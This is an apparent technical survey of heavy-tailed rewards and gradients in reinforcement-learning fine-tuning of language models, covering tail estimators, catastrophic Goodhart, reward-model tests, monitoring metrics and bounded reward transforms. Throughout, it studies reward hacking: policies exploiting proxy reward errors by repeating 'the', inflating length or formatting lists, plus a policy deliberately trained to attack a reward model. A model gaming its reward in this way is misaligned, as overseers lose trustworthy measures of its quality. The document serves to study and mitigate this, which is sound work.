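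Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a normal variable and 9 for an exponential one, and it is infinite for a power law with a tail index of 4 or less. But the kurtosis of a sample of n values cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), which is about 62 for 64 values. When the true kurtosis is infinite, the sample kurtosis keeps rising with n. Garg and colleagues observed this on simulated power-law data and recommend comparing kurtosis only at equal sample sizes. Kurtosis can also be high without a long tail. For example, a pass/fail reward with a 1% success rate has a kurtosis of 98.

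The empirical moment generating function of rewards r₁, …, rₙ is

M(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ e^(t·rᵢ).

Zhang and colleagues compare the sample moment generating function M(t), the average of e^(t·reward) over n samples, with the standard normal's e^(t²/2). If the upper tail is heavy, the true function is infinite for every positive t, but the sample version is always finite. At large t, almost all of the average comes from the highest reward, so log M(t) ≈ t·(highest reward) − log n, and the curve contains little information beyond the maximum.

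M(t) depends on the location of the rewards as well as their tail, unless the rewards are centred first. Zhang and colleagues computed it before and after raising the size of each reward to the eighth power while keeping its sign. At t = −0.4, which gives the lowest rewards the most weight, M rose from 1.80 to 5,770,000, a factor of about 3.2 million. But the original M and the original slope of log M, −1.47, are almost exactly those of a constant reward of −1.47, since e^(0.4 × 1.47) = 1.80. The eighth power turns that constant into −21.8, which by itself raises M to about 6,100. The shift in the typical reward therefore accounts for a factor of about 3,400, and only the remaining factor of about 940 reflects the spread of the rewards.

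Pooling answers from different prompts can also make light-tailed scores look heavy-tailed. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that in a mixture of normal distributions, the component with the largest variance dominates the tail. If 99% of answers come from prompts where scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 1% from prompts where it is 5, the pooled kurtosis is 14, although every component is light-tailed. Pooling can hide outliers too. In the saved GRPO groups described earlier, scores varied about seven times as much across the dataset as within a typical group, so a reward far outside its own group's range could go unnoticed in the pooled histogram.

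### Events rarer than one in the sample size

We can't measure values that don't appear in the sample. If an event has probability q, a sample of n independent answers misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). When q = 1/n, this is about 37%. A developer who has seen no such event in n answers can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its probability is below about 3/n.

Suppose a scorer returns 1,000 for one answer in 100,000 and standard normal noise otherwise. A sample of 16,000 answers has an 85% chance of missing the extreme reward, and all four instruments would then indicate a normal distribution, even though the true variance is about 11 instead of 1. A training run of 1,000 batches of 512 answers would include the extreme reward about five times even if the policy never changed, and training could make it more frequent after it first appears.

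A moderate sample is enough to reveal a power law that holds over the whole range. Behnamnia and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 draws each from a normal distribution and a power-law-type distribution with a tail index of 1.5. The normal draws span a range of less than 10, while the largest draw from the other distribution is around 400. An isolated fault in a scorer is much harder to find, because the ordinary scores show no sign of it.

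If rare events continue a pattern visible among common ones, a sample can be used to forecast events too rare to appear in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for the probability p that a prompt elicits an unwanted behaviour. It assumes that the extreme values of −log(−log p) behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, and uses this to forecast p for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The paper motivates this assumption partly by analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining. The same method could apply to rewards, but the forecast would fail for a string of tokens that triggers a fault unrelated to whatever makes ordinary answers score well.

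### Tests of reward-model scores

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, which had both performed reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. (The paper's main text lists Llama 7B-chat in place of Starling, but its plots and results are for Starling.) They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, each starting with five random tokens.

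The OpenAssistant model's scores on random text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on the model-written text also looked approximately normal, apart from a left skew. The exponential quantile plot of Starling's scores bent downwards, as expected for a light tail, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize.

It is unclear whether Starling's scores on random text have a heavy tail. They were slightly right-skewed with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier on the exponential quantile plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest values but fluctuated when lower values were included. Kwa and colleagues consider this consistent with a light tail, and the calculation above supports them, since an exponential sample gives 0.18 at the top 1%. A power law with H = 0.20 would have a tail index of 5, which is heavy enough for the catastrophic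 Goodhart theorem to apply. Its variance would still be finite, so it would not cause the slow convergence that occurs with infinite-variance rewards.

Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the model-written text, because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than a random-token generator. That sample cannot rule out events rarer than about one in 5,300, and its texts differ from answers to users' prompts because they are short and begin with random tokens. A directed search for high-scoring sequences found none that would raise mean reward much. A policy that used the best sequence found in 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, at a KL divergence of 13 nats.

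A newer measurement avoids pooling over prompts. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete each one 5,000 times. Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent family of open reward models, scored the completions. The bulk of each score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. These distributions are closer than pooled ones to the rewards within a GRPO group, where every answer shares a prompt.

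Li, Qian and Mou use the finding to predict the best score among N answers from far fewer than N samples. They fit a normal tail to the mean and variance of the highest scores and extrapolate from it. Their error bound assumes that the tail stays normal beyond the data, and 5,000 completions are too few to test this assumption for events rarer than about one in 1,700.

### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

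The theorems concern the error X in the proxy reward U = V + X, where V is true utility, but the experiments above measured only U. If X and V are independent, a light upper tail in U does imply a light upper tail in X. For any constant c,

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > −c) · P(X > t + c).

If we choose c so that V usually exceeds −c, the first factor is a fixed positive number. If X had a heavy upper tail, U would then have one too.

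If error and true utility are not independent, large errors can cancel large utilities. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this but call it unusual and do not expect it in practice. It seems less unusual when true utility has a heavy tail. Suppose an answer is worth 1,000 and the reward model gives it a 5. The error is −995, but the score looks ordinary, so training misses a rare success.

The opposite case is more dangerous. If an answer is harmful enough to have a true reward of −1,000 and the reward model scores it 2, the error is +1,002, and again the score looks ordinary. A histogram of scores would not reveal such answers, however often they occurred. Training would not particularly favor them, because their proxy reward is not high, but it would not discourage them either.

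Detecting either case requires comparing the proxy reward with a better score for the same answers. The comparison is only approximate, because this better score, the gold reward, usually comes from another reward model with its own errors, and the two scores may use different scales. The gold model could also miss the same extreme utilities as the proxy.

In earlier experiments with OpenAI's reward models, heavy optimisation lowered quality. Kwa and colleagues offer three possible reasons: error and utility might be dependent, stronger search methods might find heavy tails in open models, or OpenAI's models might have heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

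### Gradient tails in simulated robot control

The most detailed study of tails during policy-gradient training predates current language-model methods. Garg and colleagues trained PPO on eight continuous control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 30 random seeds per task. At every tenth batch of new data, they froze the networks and computed the kurtosis of the lengths of 64 per-sample gradients. They report its fourth root, which is about 1.3 for normal data. With 64 samples, this figure cannot exceed 2.8 even for a distribution with infinite variance, so the study shows trends in tail weight but does not establish a tail index.

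To separate the causes, they removed three safeguards from PPO: the clips on likelihood ratios and value network updates, and the limit on gradient norm. A small learning rate kept successive policies close together without these safeguards. On the first step after sampling, the growth in the tails came from the advantages, mainly the negative ones. The value network's gradients followed the same trend as the policy's. A2C, an older method that does not reuse its data, started with similarly heavy tails, but they grew more slowly.

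On later steps with the same data, the likelihood ratios became the source of the growth in kurtosis. Garg and colleagues examined the 320 gradient steps on one set of samples at three stages: the start of training, half the maximum reward and the maximum reward. The kurtosis of the policy gradients rose as the current policy moved away from the sampling policy, most strongly early in training. When they divided out the ratio, the kurtosis stayed flat.

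The control policies draw actions from normal distributions, which helps to explain the effect. If the sampling policy has standard deviation σ₀ and the current one has a larger standard deviation σ₁ around the same mean, the ratio has a power-law tail with index

a = σ₁² / (σ₁² − σ₀²).

A 10% increase in standard deviation gives a tail index of 5.8, and a 50% increase gives 1.8, for which the variance is infinite. A language model draws from a finite vocabulary, so the ratio for a token sampled with probability p cannot exceed 1/p, although this bound is still 1,000 when p = 0.001.

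Garg and colleagues then tested whether these tails affect learning by limiting large negative advantages, with a threshold tuned separately for each task. The tails of the advantages stayed roughly constant during training, and performance improved on five tasks and did not change on the other three. Because they chose each threshold for its performance, the improvement comes partly from that selection. They describe the test as a demonstration rather than a practical method.

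Another experiment, using PPO without safeguards, made the tails of the likelihood ratios heavier by raising the number of passes over each set of samples from the usual 10 to 20 and 30. Performance fell, and training became unstable at 30 passes. The tails of the advantages barely changed, and the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. But more passes also let the policy overfit to old data, so the heavier tails may not be the only cause of the worse performance and instability.

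PPO's three usual safeguards offset much of the extra tail weight on later steps but left the advantages as heavy-tailed as before. Garg and colleagues therefore replaced the safeguards with a robust average of the gradients. They split each batch of 64 into eight blocks, averaged the gradients in each block, and took the geometric median of those averages, which is the vector with the smallest total distance to them.

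On seven of the eight tasks, this version clearly outperformed PPO without safeguards and nearly matched standard PPO. Garg and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipping works mainly by counteracting heavy tails. The result is consistent with that, but the geometric median also changes the length and direction of ordinary updates, so the comparison does not establish that counteracting heavy tails caused the improvement.

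The main lesson for language models is the method of dividing out one factor at a time, but the specific cause may not apply to them. GRPO has no value network, so it cannot produce the overestimates that Garg and colleagues say caused their negative advantages. PPO has one, but in language-model training it usually predicts a single reward given at the end of an answer, whereas the control tasks gave rewards throughout.

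### Language-model training since 2025

Published measurements of reward, advantage or gradient tails during reinforcement learning of language models appear to be scarce. The closest are from Zhang and colleagues, who used GRPO to train a policy to attack a Skywork reward model. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and Rényi penalties made the tail less heavy. Because the policy was trained to find faults, the result shows that optimisation can reach unusually high scores on a model from the same family that looked light-tailed in ordinary sampling, but not how often normal training does so.

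More evidence on gradient noise comes from settings where extreme rewards are not the proposed explanation. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy-tailed noise while pretraining nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text, and the noise grew in proportion to the gradient. The paper estimates the tail index with a method that Garg and colleagues criticise because it assumes a particular symmetric family of distributions. On normal data confined to a few directions, versions of the method returned an index of 1.1 when the correct value was 2. The paper's histograms may well show heavy tails, but its estimate of the tail index is less reliable.

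*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and a related vision-language model on question-answering data using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full network. At five checkpoints, the batch-gradient errors closely matched synthetic data from a fitted heavy-tailed model, especially from step 1,250 onwards. The errors were generally larger when the parameters were farther from their final values, so a tail measured at one checkpoint may not describe the rest of the run.

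If pretraining gradients are already heavy-tailed, a heavy-tailed gradient in a reinforcement-learning run is weak evidence that its rewards are heavy-tailed. A language-model version of Garg and colleagues' test would compare the per-answer gradients on the first step with and without the advantages, then repeat the comparison on later steps with and without the likelihood ratios. Language models would also need this test because their score functions may be heavy-tailed themselves, since answers differ greatly in length and each token adds a term.

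### What to log during a run

A developer can monitor extreme rewards with a few numbers per update. The table shows three of them, along with the highest raw reward, for the earlier batch of 64 groups of eight answers. Rewards in each group range from 0.1 to 0.8, except in one group, where a reward of 100 replaces the 0.8. The gradient lengths are calculated assuming perpendicular score functions of equal length.

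| Logged quantity | Ordinary batch | Reward of 100, mean subtracted | Reward of 100, also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest answer's share of total absolute advantage | 0.3% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Spread retained in the worst group | 0.87 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Gradient length, relative to the ordinary batch | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Highest raw reward | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |

To detect an update that depends on one sample, developers can compute the largest absolute advantage as a share of the total absolute advantage. This works well when the algorithm only subtracts a baseline, but GRPO's normalisation nearly hides the outlier. The share can also rise when nothing is wrong, because correct answers are rare. If three answers out of 512 pass a test and the algorithm subtracts the batch mean, each of the three accounts for 17% of the total. On later steps, developers can multiply each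 advantage by its likelihood ratio before computing the share, so that they also detect extreme ratios.

The retained spread is the standard deviation of a group's rewards after removing the one farthest from the median, divided by the standard deviation of the full group. A low value means that one outlier dominates the standard deviation GRPO divides by, which shrinks the differences between the other answers. The ratio can stay high when there are two equal outliers, because removing one leaves the other. Using the median absolute deviation of the whole group as the numerator fixes this for up to three outliers in eight. The retained spread is uninformative for pass/fail rewards, because a group with a single success always gives zero.

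Tail quantiles of the raw reward can reveal a gradual change that no single batch shows. One batch of 512 is too small for a 99.9th percentile, but 20 batches contain about ten answers above it. A useful summary is

(99.9th percentile − median) / (99th percentile − median),

which, unlike the Hill estimate, does not depend on the zero or scale of the scores. It is 1.3 for a normal distribution, 1.6 for an exponential one, 2.6 for a power law with a = 3 and 4.9 for one with a = 1.5. The ratio stays the same if the policy learns to exploit an error in every answer, because the whole distribution then moves. Logging the quantiles themselves, alongside those of the starting policy, covers that case. The same calculation on the lower tail catches extreme penalties. Neither can detect an event too rare to appear in the window.

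Gradient length is useful only if the program records it before clipping, which shortens all large gradients to the same length. Extreme advantages, likelihood ratios and score functions can all increase it, so finding the cause of a jump requires further diagnosis. A gradient can also have a normal length but point in the wrong direction. In the last column of the table, the outlier's group contributes a gradient of the usual length that no longer separates good ordinary answers from poor ones.

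None of these numbers shows whether a high reward is correct, so someone has to read the answers. When faults are rare and produce high scores, reading the highest-scoring answers finds them far more efficiently than reading random ones. Reviewers should also read answers that stand out only within their group, because a pooled ranking can miss them. A reviewer would have immediately spotted the answers full of "the" in Kwa and colleagues' PPO experiment, but could miss a subtle factual error. This selection would also leave out a harmful answer with an ordinary score, so reviewers also need some random answers and some from prompts where mistakes would do serious harm.

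## Stress tests: training on rewards made heavy-tailed on purpose

Because the reward models measured so far look mostly light-tailed, researchers studying extreme rewards in training usually have to create them. They can then compare two runs that differ only in the tail of the reward, so the tail explains any difference in the outcome. This kind of test cannot show how often heavy tails occur in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues, who ran a large test of this kind on a language model, say they do not claim their original reward was heavy-tailed.

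### A power transform of the proxy reward

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned on dialogues. A 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on a public set of human preferences, supplied the proxy reward. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the gold reward and had no influence on training. The researchers rescaled the proxy scores using answers from the starting policy to 256 prompts, then replaced each score r by

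sign(r)·|r|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

The transform keeps the order of the answers, and κ = 1 leaves the reward unchanged. If the original scores have tails no heavier than a normal variable's, the transformed scores are sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ.

| κ | θ | Score of 0.5 becomes | Score of 2 becomes | Score of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0.016 | 64 | 729 |
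| 8 | 1/4 | 0.004 | 256 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

Each run used GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, with four answers per prompt and at most 128 tokens per answer. The objective was the average transformed reward minus β times a Rényi divergence from the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 and varied the order α from 1, where the divergence equals KL, to 10. Every ten steps, they measured both rewards on 128 held-out prompts.

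Under KL, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. With κ above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off, and it kept increasing with the proxy reward over the range the runs reached. Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast between KL and orders 2 and 4 when a policy exploited faults in an unmodified reward model.

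With 128 evaluation prompts, the standard error of the average gold reward is about 9% of the standard deviation of the scores, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain a large collapse. Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated runs with different random seeds. The levelling-off appears across nine orders and three values of κ, which partly makes up for this, but the evidence for the collapse under KL comes from only three settings.

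They attribute the collapse to rare extreme rewards that dominate the gradient and cause abrupt, local changes in the policy, which increase the KL penalty only slightly. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but the transform and the choice of coefficients also change other things.

### Side effects of the transform

At κ = 8, scores of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.000003 and 0.017, so a clear difference between two ordinary answers almost disappears. Near a score of 2, the transform multiplies small differences by 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024. If the algorithm uses these differences without rescaling them, β = 1 restrains the policy there about as much as β = 0.001 would with the original scores. Raising κ therefore makes the tail heavier and also weakens the penalty on high-scoring answers.

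A run with the original reward and a much smaller β would help separate these effects. If the gold reward also collapsed in that run, a weak penalty would be enough to explain the result. This is plausible because Laidlaw and colleagues' unpenalised runs on an ordinary reward model also lost true reward.

The transform also keeps answers in the same order but can change the order of policies. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 1, while another writes an answer that scores 2 in 1% of cases and otherwise scores 0. Their average original scores are 1 and 0.02. At κ = 8 the averages become 1 and 2.56, so the second policy now ranks higher. If the gold reward roughly follows the original score, training towards the second policy lowers the gold reward. This would happen even if every proxy score were accurate, because the transform rewards rare successes so heavily.

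The transform's effect also depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary for a reward model. The moment generating function that Zhang and colleagues published for the KL run, discussed in the previous section, implies that the original scores clustered around −1.47. If they were roughly normal, their standard deviation was at most about 0.25. Around −1.5, the transform magnifies differences instead of flattening them. For example, scores of −1.4 and −1.6 become −14.8 and −42.9. In that sample, it must have produced many large penalties and few, if any, large positive rewards. Catastrophic Goodhart concerns the upper tail, so a plot showing only that the transformed rewards are more spread out does not establish that the theorem's condition holds.

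### Whether the advantages were already bounded

The explanation based on a dominant gradient also depends on whether GRPO divided each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues don't specify this in their experimental section or appendix. According to the documentation for TRL, a common training library from Hugging Face, GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation, but users can turn this off.

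With the division, no advantage in a group of four can exceed √3 ≈ 1.73, whatever the value of κ, so the transform can change only the relative weights within a group. The table shows its effect on two groups of scores.

| Original scores | κ | Advantages, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 2.0 | 1 | −1.12, −0.52, +0.07, +1.57 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 2.0 | 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.57, +1.73 |
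| −1.6, −1.5, −1.4, −1.3 | 1 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| −1.6, −1.5, −1.4, −1.3 | 8 | −1.53, −0.21, +0.62, +1.12 |

In the first group, the best answer's advantage rises by only 10%, but the other three answers' advantages no longer differ from one another. In the second group, whose scores resemble the sample around −1.47, the eighth power barely changes the update.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether Zhang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation. If they did, an extreme reward could not dominate the batch by its size, and the collapse must have come from lost comparisons, repeated reinforcement of the top answer or some other cause. If they did not, extreme rewards could dominate, but raising κ also weakened the penalty relative to the reward. Running both versions and logging the largest share of the total absolute advantage held by any one answer would show which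 mechanism caused the collapse.

### Equal coefficients, unequal penalties

The comparison between KL and higher orders has a similar problem. For orders above 1, the Rényi divergence between two distributions is never smaller than the KL divergence and grows with the order, so raising the order with β fixed at 1 makes the penalty stronger. If a policy raises the probability of one answer from 0.001 to 0.1 and scales down all the others by the same factor, the penalty is 0.37 under KL, 2.4 at order 2 and 4.3 at order 10.

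For small changes spread over many answers, the Rényi divergence of order α is approximately α times the KL divergence, so order 10 with β = 1 acts much like KL with β = 10. A policy under the stronger penalty may avoid a collapse only because it changes less. A gold reward that levels off is good evidence for the higher orders only if those runs reached the proxy rewards at which the gold reward declined under KL.

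A fairer test would tune the penalty coefficient β separately for each order, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for KL and chi-squared penalties. In theory, higher orders should still have an advantage after this tuning when rewards are heavy-tailed. Runs that use the same β for every order can't show whether an advantage comes from the higher order itself or from a stronger penalty.

Plots of reward against divergence are a partial remedy if every run uses the same measure of divergence, but high-order divergences are hard to estimate. Zhang and colleagues used 16 prompts to estimate them. Suppose a policy has raised an answer's probability from 0.00001 to 0.01. The order-10 divergence is about 6.4, but a sample of 16 answers misses that answer 85% of the time, and the estimate is then close to zero. A penalty estimated from a few sampled answers during training has the same weakness.

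The gold reward also comes from a model. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a substitute for unobserved human judgement, and chose it because it correlates better with human ratings than the proxy does. The policy is not trained directly on the gold reward, so a steep fall in it is a meaningful warning. A plateau is weaker evidence because the proxy and gold models may share errors. The exploited reward model belonged to the same Skywork family as the gold model, so strong performance under ordinary conditions does not rule out serious faults. Human ratings of answers from before and after the collapse would be a better check.

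### Adding centred Weibull noise

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the original score and added random noise to it. They drew a Weibull variable Z with shape k between 0.2 and 0.5, where a smaller k means a heavier tail, and subtracted its mean. The scale η of the noise was the estimated standard error of the proxy reward for that answer. At every noise level, the gold reward typically rose along with the proxy reward and then levelled off.

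The main text states that KL was unstable with both constructions, but the appendix lists noise runs only at orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Those runs show that training with higher-order penalties tolerated this noise, but not that KL would have done worse.

Adding this noise can reveal unstable updates, but it cannot reproduce catastrophic Goodhart. The noise has mean zero for every answer, so it leaves each answer's expected reward unchanged. The policy that maximizes average reward minus a penalty is therefore the same with and without noise, and the policy has no extreme error to exploit.

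When the tail is this heavy, subtracting the mean makes most noise draws negative. At k = 0.2 the mean of Z is 120η, and 93% of draws fall below it. The median of the centred noise is about −120η. If two answers have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2, the noise typically lowers their rewards by 12 and 24, so the less certain answer usually ends up 12 points behind. Rare positive draws offset this in a plain average.

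Dividing by the group's standard deviation caps those rare draws, so the less certain answer usually receives a negative advantage and occasionally a positive one that is too small to compensate. On average, the update discourages answers whose proxy scores are uncertain, which could itself protect against exploiting the proxy. Giving every answer noise of the same scale would remove this effect.

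### Earlier evidence from value-based learning

Zhuang and Sui ran earlier noise tests on algorithms that estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. In two small artificial environments, they gave the most valuable options symmetric noise with a tail index of 1.1 and a steadier but less valuable option normally distributed noise. In one environment, the steady option had an average reward of 1.2 and the best noisy option had an average reward of 2.

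The robust algorithms Heavy-UCRL2 and Heavy-Q-Learning collected more reward over 30 random seeds than ordinary Q-learning and a method based on normal distributions. The other two methods did better at first but settled on an inferior option before sampling the noisy ones enough, as the theory predicts when confidence margins are too narrow.

Zhuang and Sui then tested Heavy-DQN on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The standard reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. They added symmetric noise with a tail index of 1.1 and a scale of 5, so that on about 0.4% of steps the noise exceeds 500 in magnitude. Heavy-DQN set a reward to zero if its magnitude was above

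(0.015·n)^(1/1.05),

where n counts earlier uses of the same action in similar states. Over 24 seeds, it quickly reached a nearly optimal policy. The same network with rewards clipped to between −5 and 5, or with no clipping, got stuck in worse policies. Zhuang and Sui tuned the constant 0.015 and the fixed clipping range, and left the other settings the same.

The adaptive threshold may have helped by encouraging exploration as well as by limiting noise. It stays below 1 until an action has been used about 67 times, and until then the rule sets even a noise-free reward of −1 to zero. This makes rarely tried actions look better than they are. After 10,000 uses the threshold is about 118, so frequently used actions receive noisier rewards than under the fixed clip.

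The fixed clip shrinks the expected reward of every step by the same factor, so it does not change which policy is best on this task. The adaptive rule's advantage therefore cannot come from avoiding a bias in the clipped objective. Testing fixed clipping with an added exploration bonus would show how much of the gain came from noise control.

The result does not transfer directly to language models. They rarely produce the same full answer twice, so a count-based threshold would need a way to group similar answers. The policy in the test also could not make the noise larger in its favour.

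### Flipped labels and errors a policy can cause

Training on flipped pass/fail labels is a different stress test from adding rare large errors. If a checker gives the wrong label at random in 10% of cases, the gap in expected reward between correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but the reward distribution remains light-tailed.

Under GRPO, one very large reward error can distort advantages far more than a flipped label. Suppose a group has four correct answers with reward 1 and four incorrect answers with reward 0. The advantages of correct and incorrect answers then differ by 2. If the checker wrongly passes one incorrect answer, the gap among the other seven is 2.07. If the scorer instead gives that answer a reward of 100, the gap falls to 0.03. A method that handles flipped labels well may therefore still fail when rewards contain large errors.

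When every answer in a group is wrong, one false pass produces exactly the same advantages as one reward of 100. Ordinary checker mistakes on difficult prompts can therefore have the same effect as an extreme reward, even if the rewards are not heavy-tailed.

The effect of a reward error depends as much on whether the policy can cause it as on its size. If a scorer adds 100 to one answer in 1,000 at random, every answer is equally likely to benefit, so the errors mostly add noise and erase useful comparisons. If the scorer instead adds 100 to every answer containing a particular phrase, and the starting policy uses that phrase in one answer in 1,000, the initial reward distribution could be identical, but each update reinforces the phrase and makes the error more common. The error in Kwa and colleagues' PPO experiment with the word "the" was of this second kind.

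## Training comparisons: bounding or rescaling the reward

The simplest protection against an extreme reward is to replace the score r with some function f(r) before the algorithm computes an advantage, leaving the rest of the training loop unchanged. The practice is older than language-model training. DeepMind's Atari-playing network DQN limited every reward to between −1 and 1. Llama 2's developers standardised their reward-model scores before combining them with the KL penalty, which puts scores on a common scale but leaves an outlier as extreme as before relative to the other scores.

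### What each transform does to an extreme reward

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Multiplying every reward by a constant c also preserves the order of policies by average reward, and under a KL penalty it has the same effect as dividing β by c. Other transforms generally change which policy is best. Under a KL penalty the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(f(r(y))/β).

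If f has an upper limit, this optimum exists however heavy the tail of r is, but how far the policy can move still depends on β. For a reward between 0 and 1, the weights of two answers can differ by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and e^200 at β = 0.005.

The table shows how common transforms change rewards of 100 and −100. The calculations assume that ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution, the reference answer scores 0, and the mean μ, standard deviation s and percentiles come from earlier ordinary batches. The last column shows the difference between the GRPO advantages of the 0.1 and 0.7 answers in the earlier group of eight, where seven rewards range from 0.1 to 0.7 and one is 100. With untransformed rewards, this difference was 2.62 without the outlier and 0.018 with it.

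| Transform | f(r) | r = 100 | r = −100 | Gap under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | r limited to [−5, 5] | 5 | −5 | 0.39 |
| Running normalisation | (r − μ)/s | 100 | −100 | 0.018 |
| Clip at one standard deviation | r limited to [μ − s, μ + s] | 1 | −1 | 2.20 |
| Running min–max | (r − min)/(max − min) | 1 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Percentile scaling | (r − median)/(95th − 5th percentile) | 30 | −30 | 0.018 |
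| Signed logarithm | sign(r)·log(1 + abs(r)) | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0.31 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile) | 0 | −101 | 1.05 |
| Sigmoid | σ(r − reference) | 1 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Rank in the group | (rank − 1)/(G − 1) | 1 | 0 | 2.62 |

Running normalisation and percentile scaling rescale rewards by a constant while their statistics stay fixed, so they don't limit an outlier. Once the outlier enters a window of 1,000 scores, a reward of 100 raises s, the divisor in running normalisation, from 1 to 3.3. This shrinks the differences between ordinary scores to less than a third of their former size, but the percentiles hardly move. Min–max scaling does limit the outlier, but a single reward of 100 then sets the maximum. If the maximum never resets, scores that used to span 0 to 1 occupy only 0 to 0.08 for the rest of the run.

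Taking the logarithm of a reward turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, since P(X > t) = t^(−a) implies P(log X > t) = e^(−at). The weight of a large original reward r in the KL optimum then grows roughly as r^(1/β) instead of exponentially. For a power law, the optimum exists only if β is above 1/a, which is about 0.67 when a = 1.5.

Replacing rewards with ranks removes the outlier's size, along with all other information about how much better one answer is than another. It also leaves no fixed objective to maximise, because the average rank within a group is one half whatever answers the policy produces. Ranking each answer against a fixed set of reference answers avoids this second problem.

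### A log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transform from what the trained model should do. They want it to write answers that are "good", meaning that people would prefer them to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer is good with probability σ(r − r_ref). Setting

f(r) = log σ(r − r_ref)

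makes the KL optimum multiply each answer's starting probability by this probability raised to the power 1/β.

Above the reference, the function flattens quickly. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Well below the reference, the function is nearly a straight line with slope 1. It therefore removes almost all of an extreme positive error but leaves an extreme negative error at full size.

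Wang and colleagues tested the transform on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, with PPO and public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The researchers trained policies with each reward at several values of β and compared win rates at equal KL divergence. Policies trained with the transformed reward had higher win rates at every divergence, both when a larger reward model scored the responses and when a prompted PaLM 2 model did. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxy, so the PaLM 2 results are more independent evidence.

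At similar KL, the transformed reward produced fewer very high or very low scores. Policies trained on it also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, both of which raised reward-model scores. Because Wang and colleagues varied β for both rewards, a stronger effective penalty is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The transform also changes the effect of adding two rewards. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so a very high score on one measure fully offsets a poor score on the other. With transformed rewards and β = 1, the probability of the balanced answer relative to the uneven one increases by a factor of 1.8.

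### Bounded rewards under PPO

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several reward transforms in one setting, training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model agreed with about 70% of held-out preferences. The paper's own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref), which is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer beats a reference answer.

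The table shows their results after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each policy with the starting model and adjusts for answer length, while MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Running normalisation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
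| Clip at one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Running min–max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

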